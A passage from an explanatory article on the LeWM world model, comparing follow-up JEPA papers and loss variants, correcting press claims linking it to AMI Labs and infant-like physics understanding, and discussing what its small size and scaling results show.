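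L = L_pred + 0.09 · SIGReg + 0.09 · L_state + 0.05 · L_pred-state + 0.05 · L_inv

L_state measures how well a small network can estimate the true physical state from a series of real embeddings. The network has a memory, so it can combine several images to estimate velocity. L_pred-state does the same with predicted embeddings. L_inv penalises the encoder if changes in brightness, contrast or colour change the direction of the embedding. The planner does not need the small network after training.

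Man and colleagues added the terms one after another and planned with CEM each time. Their Push-T tests are harder than the original ones. In a typical test, the object has to move about five times as far as it does in the 25-action clips used to train their action-proposal network.

| Loss | Push-T success (%) | OGBench-Cube success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM's loss | 56.9 | 72.8 |
| With L_state | 55.7 | 75.4 |
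| With L_state and L_inv | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| With all three terms | 79.4 | 78.6 |

On Push-T, supervision with the physical state (L_state) made no clear difference by itself. Success rose by almost 24 points only when the encoder was also trained to ignore changes in appearance (L_inv). Man and colleagues didn't test L_inv without L_state, so the gain may depend on both. On OGBench-Cube, each term added at most a few points. Most versions were trained only once, so differences that small could be due to chance.

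G-JEPA's advantage over LeWM grew with distance to the goal. In a separate set of Push-T tests with goals 75 steps away, G-JEPA succeeded in 47.5% of tests and LeWM in 16.5%. Adding a network that proposes actions raised G-JEPA's success rate to 55.2%. In Two-Room, where LeWM already reached 99%, G-JEPA reached 97%.

Two papers from August 2026 use related methods. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) introduces PSG-JEPA, which learns to recover a robot's measured state from one embedding and the change in its joint angles from a pair of embeddings. The second target trains the model directly on movement, which a single image can't show. *PhyLatent* (2026) combines training on physical states and resistance to appearance changes with extra training on how different actions change the outcome. When Man and colleagues retrained PSG-JEPA, it reached 75.4% on OGBench-Cube but only 17.3% on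 their Push-T tests, for which they had to write the configuration themselves.

All three methods need data beyond the images and actions that LeWM uses. A robot can usually measure its own joint angles, but finding the position and angle of a block on a real table would require extra sensors or hand labelling.

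## Is it AMI Labs' model, and does it learn physics like a baby?

LeWM is the work of university researchers and a Samsung laboratory, not AMI Labs, the company LeCun co-founded after leaving Meta. Press coverage often confused LeWM with AMI Labs' work, and some articles said it understood gravity and hidden objects, which its creators never tested. The comparison with babies has a better basis, because the paper's surprise test comes from infant research, but LeWM learns very differently from an infant.

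### The link to AMI Labs

The paper lists its lead author, Maes, at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and at the Université de Montréal. It lists Le Lidec and LeCun at New York University (NYU), Scieur at Mila, the Université de Montréal and Samsung SAIL, and Balestriero at Brown University. Scieur supervised Maes's doctoral work, according to Maes's personal website.

LeWM is connected to AMI Labs through LeCun. His biographical note in LeCun and Manyika lists him as the company's executive chairman and a professor at NYU. AMI Labs announced in March 2026 that it had raised more than $1 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to the Wired report behind Slashdot's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion To Build AI*. LeWM appeared the same month, so readers could easily take it for the company's first result.

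LeCun had also described the company as a continuation of his earlier research. In the post announcing his departure from Meta, quoted by Fortune (2025), he said he would continue a programme pursued "with colleagues at FAIR [Meta's research laboratory], at NYU, and beyond". LeWM fits that programme, but this doesn't make it a company project. The French outlet Numerama's summary in Ground News' *The Worldmodel* distinguishes the two, presenting LeWM as something to look at while waiting for AMI Labs' first discoveries.

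The ties have grown closer since. Le Lidec is now a postdoctoral researcher at AMI Labs in Paris, according to French Tech Journal's *Quentin Le Lidec*, a profile on a site that tracks the company. Balestriero's position is less clear. *H-JEPA*, from October 2026, lists Balestriero at AMI Labs and Brown, while *LeWAM*, from the same month, lists only Brown. Balestriero has not publicly announced a job at the company, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). Counting LeCun, three of LeWM's five creators had some connection with AMI Labs by October.

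AMI Labs isn't among the institutions that produced LeWM, but its researchers are building on it. All five researchers behind H-JEPA list AMI Labs as an affiliation, and their model uses LeWM as its lowest level.

### How the coverage described it

Agenda Digitale names most of the institutions correctly but presents the paper as part of the "industrial strategy" that LeCun set out when he left Meta. It also lists Samsung among AMI Labs' investors. Scieur works at a Samsung laboratory, but this connection is not evidence that AMI Labs took part in the research.

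Financial Express goes further, presenting AMI Labs as a gamble on giving AI common sense and citing LeWM as one of LeCun's breakthroughs and a "victory of elegant mathematics over brute force". Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) also links academic preprints to the company's $1.03 billion. Unlike Financial Express, it explains at length when the results apply, including the theorem's requirement that the training data cover the world evenly.

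On 29 May, Rios (2026) reported in the Brazilian newspaper Correio 24 Horas that LeWM tries to learn the intuitive physics that people rely on from childhood. The article calls LeCun Meta's chief AI scientist, a post he had given up months earlier. He told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Rios credits the Swiss newspaper Tages-Anzeiger for the article's information, so some of its errors may have originated there.

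Other mistakes are easy to check against the paper. The table includes two from the newsletter Ninzaverse and one from French Tech Journal's page on *LeWorldModel*.

| Claim | Source | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM succeeds in 86% to 96% of tests on tasks such as Push-T and OGBench-Cube | Agenda Digitale | Its published score on OGBench-Cube is 74% |
| Success stays above 80% over two orders of magnitude of λ | Agenda Digitale | The range from 0.01 to 0.2 is twentyfold |
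| LeWM matched or beat more complicated models | Ninzaverse | DINO-WM beat it on two of the four tasks |
| On Push-T, LeWM beat models that had the robot's joint data | Ninzaverse | Push-T has no joints; the extra input was the dot's position |
| The paper dates from March 2025 and involves Meta's FAIR | French Tech Journal | It dates from March 2026 and lists no Meta laboratory |

French Tech Journal's page also has a live browser demo, where visitors are invited to watch LeWM imagine 300 possible futures in its latent space. But according to the technical notes, a "kinematic" planner moves the agent, and LeWM's encoder then processes each new image. The live part therefore seems to demonstrate the encoder but not the predictor that makes LeWM a world model.

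### Gravity, hidden objects and causes

Rios names gravity, object permanence and causality among the things LeWM tries to learn. Gravity has no visible effect in Two-Room, Push-T or Reacher, where everything moves in a flat plane. In the cube task, a released cube falls, so LeWM may have learned to predict that. But the team never checked whether LeWM's prediction error rises when a cube hangs in the air.

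Whether LeWM shows object permanence depends on the definition. In the slides *Learning to understand intuitive physics from natural videos*, Garrido defines it as the principle that objects don't appear out of nowhere. LeWM's jump test touches on that, because the block disappears from one place and appears in another. The usual test, in which an object goes behind a screen, is harder. Rios, citing Tages-Anzeiger, reports that LeWM can interpret simple situations when some information is hidden, but the LeWM paper describes no test of this kind.

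Causality is the best supported of the three. When Hristov and colleagues reversed the actions in Push-T, the predictor's error rose about thirtyfold, which shows knowledge of cause and effect in a narrow sense. But LeWM plans badly when only the background colour changes. A model that had separated real causes from accidental features of its recordings should still plan well after such a change.

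Financial Express's phrase "advanced physical reasoning" is too strong. LeWM predicts short movements in scenes like those it trained on, and a search uses those predictions to choose actions. *LeWAM* tested this combination on ten simulated tasks, including several that require more contact with objects than the original four. LeWM averaged 50.9%. It scored 35.4% on ToolHang and 2.8% on Transport, where the paper's own model scored 94.7% and 83.3%.

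The same article describes AMI Labs prototypes that flag when a thrown ball turns into a cube or vanishes. LeWM has not been tested on such events. The examples resemble the experiments on V-JEPA, which Quanta Magazine (2025) had discussed alongside infants' sense of object permanence. The article seems to have combined V-JEPA's results with LeWM's small size.

The paper's abstract gave the newspapers some encouragement by stating that LeWM "reliably detects physically implausible events", although the evidence consists of sudden jumps in three simulated scenes.

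### How small is 15 million parameters?

Agenda Digitale compares LeWM with language models, saying that an average one has more than 70 billion parameters and that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have trillions. It concludes that LeWM is five orders of magnitude smaller. That is about right for a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, but a model with 70 billion is only about 4,700 times LeWM's size, less than four orders of magnitude. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude are presumably estimates, since neither developer publishes them.

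A language model answers questions on thousands of subjects, while a LeWM model predicts one kind of simulated scene. That difference matters more than the arithmetic. The comparison shows that such scenes need little capacity, but it doesn't show that LeWM's design is more efficient than a language model's.

The article also claims that LeWM is better at robot planning than models with a hundred times as many parameters, which would mean 1.5 billion. DINO-WM's predictor is only about twice as large as LeWM's, and adding even the largest version of DINOv2, with 1.1 billion parameters, would not bring the total to 1.5 billion.

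### Where the comparison with babies holds

Researchers encouraged this comparison too. In slides presenting joint work with LeCun, Garrido argues for learning "like humans" and says infants acquire object permanence at three months. According to The Next Web, LeCun told a conference in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more by watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

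LeWM fits this picture in two ways. It learns without labels or rewards, and the team tested it on physics much as psychologists test infants who can't yet speak.

The amount of data is also within an infant's range. The Push-T recordings contain about 2.34 million frames, which would last 65 hours at ten frames per second. An infant who is awake for ten hours a day has had about 900 hours of experience by three months. LeWM is trained on the recordings ten times over, but even counting every pass, the total is 650 hours, less than the infant's.

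### Where it breaks down

Those 65 hours all show the same block on the same table from the same camera position. An infant sees many rooms, objects and people, and uses what it learns in one place in others. LeWM starts again from random parameters for each task, so nothing it learns about pushing a block carries over to lifting a cube.

This also changes what the surprise test shows. In a laboratory, an infant watches a display it has never seen before, after at most a short familiarisation period, so a strong reaction suggests that the infant formed an expectation elsewhere and applied it to new objects. LeWM has already been trained on thousands of recordings of its test scene, so a strong reaction shows only that it has learned how things normally move there.

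Another difference is that a baby chooses its movements and can repeat one that had an interesting result. LeWM can do neither, because it learns only from recordings. It does receive the recorded action along with every image, contrary to Ninzaverse's claim that it worked out its physical space "purely by watching". In this respect it is somewhat like a baby, who can feel its own arm move while watching what the arm does.

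Infants also form some expectations before they can grasp objects, so they must learn a lot by watching things they don't control. Unlike LeWM, V-JEPA can learn from video without recorded actions, so it fits the claim about babies better. The LeWM team lists training on large, varied video collections as future work, along with inferring the missing actions from the images.

### What LeWM adds to LeCun's case

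LeCun's broadest claim is that larger language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He told Wired that the idea that they will is "complete nonsense". LeWM is not evidence for or against this claim, because the paper tests no language model. LeWM does support a narrower claim, that a JEPA can learn from pixels without a pretrained encoder and produce embeddings compact enough for fast planning.

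Agenda Digitale takes a favourable view, arguing that LeWM demonstrates at least one route to useful AI where the problem is structure rather than scale, which lets companies without giant data centres enter the field. The evidence supports this for small simulated tasks, since independent researchers such as Singh can afford to train such a model themselves.

French Tech Journal is more sceptical, although it follows AMI Labs closely. Its page on LeWM describes the advance as making world models simpler to build, not more capable, and calls scaling the recipe a big "if". Singh's results also justify caution about the model's abilities, because the released Two-Room model reached most nearby goals but few distant ones.

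Evidence on scale came in October 2026, when Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained JEPA predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters. French Tech Journal treats the project as AMI Labs' own, but the paper lists Meta's FAIR and research institutions in Montreal. The models learned from recordings of 12 kinds of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Their prediction error followed a regular curve:

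L(C) = A · C^(α − γ ln C) + E

C is the computation used in training, E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. The γ term lets the curve bend on a logarithmic plot, where an ordinary power law would be a straight line. Lower prediction error went together with better planning, both in simulation and on a real robot arm.

In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters, trained with more than 10²² operations, solved the tasks that involved moving objects. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding. An L40S, the GPU in LeWM's speed tests, could perform at most about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in five hours, so LeWM's training probably used less than a thousandth of those 10²² operations.

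These results support LeCun's view that robots can plan with predicted embeddings, but they count against the idea that elegant mathematics makes scale unnecessary. Structure still mattered, since Zholus and colleagues found that predictors improved steadily with size when they used embeddings from V-JEPA 2.1, but not when they used those from its predecessor, V-JEPA 2. Both encoders were pretrained and frozen, so the study doesn't show how LeWM's own recipe would scale.

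*H-JEPA* tests another part of LeCun's 2022 proposal, planning at several levels of abstraction. Its three-level version reached 73% success in the AntMaze navigation task, compared with 18% for LeWM. To test whether more abstract embeddings alone explained the gain, the researchers kept a single-level search but measured the distance to the goal in the three-level model's higher-level latent spaces. Success was only 21% to 22%. A hierarchy that planned over several time scales but used one latent space for all levels reached little more than half of H-JEPA's success rate. The gain therefore seems to require both longer steps and separate levels of abstraction.

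The researchers added an inverse-dynamics term to LeWM's two loss terms when they moved to DROID, a collection of real-robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects change from one episode to the next. They judged the plans against recordings and did not run them on a robot.
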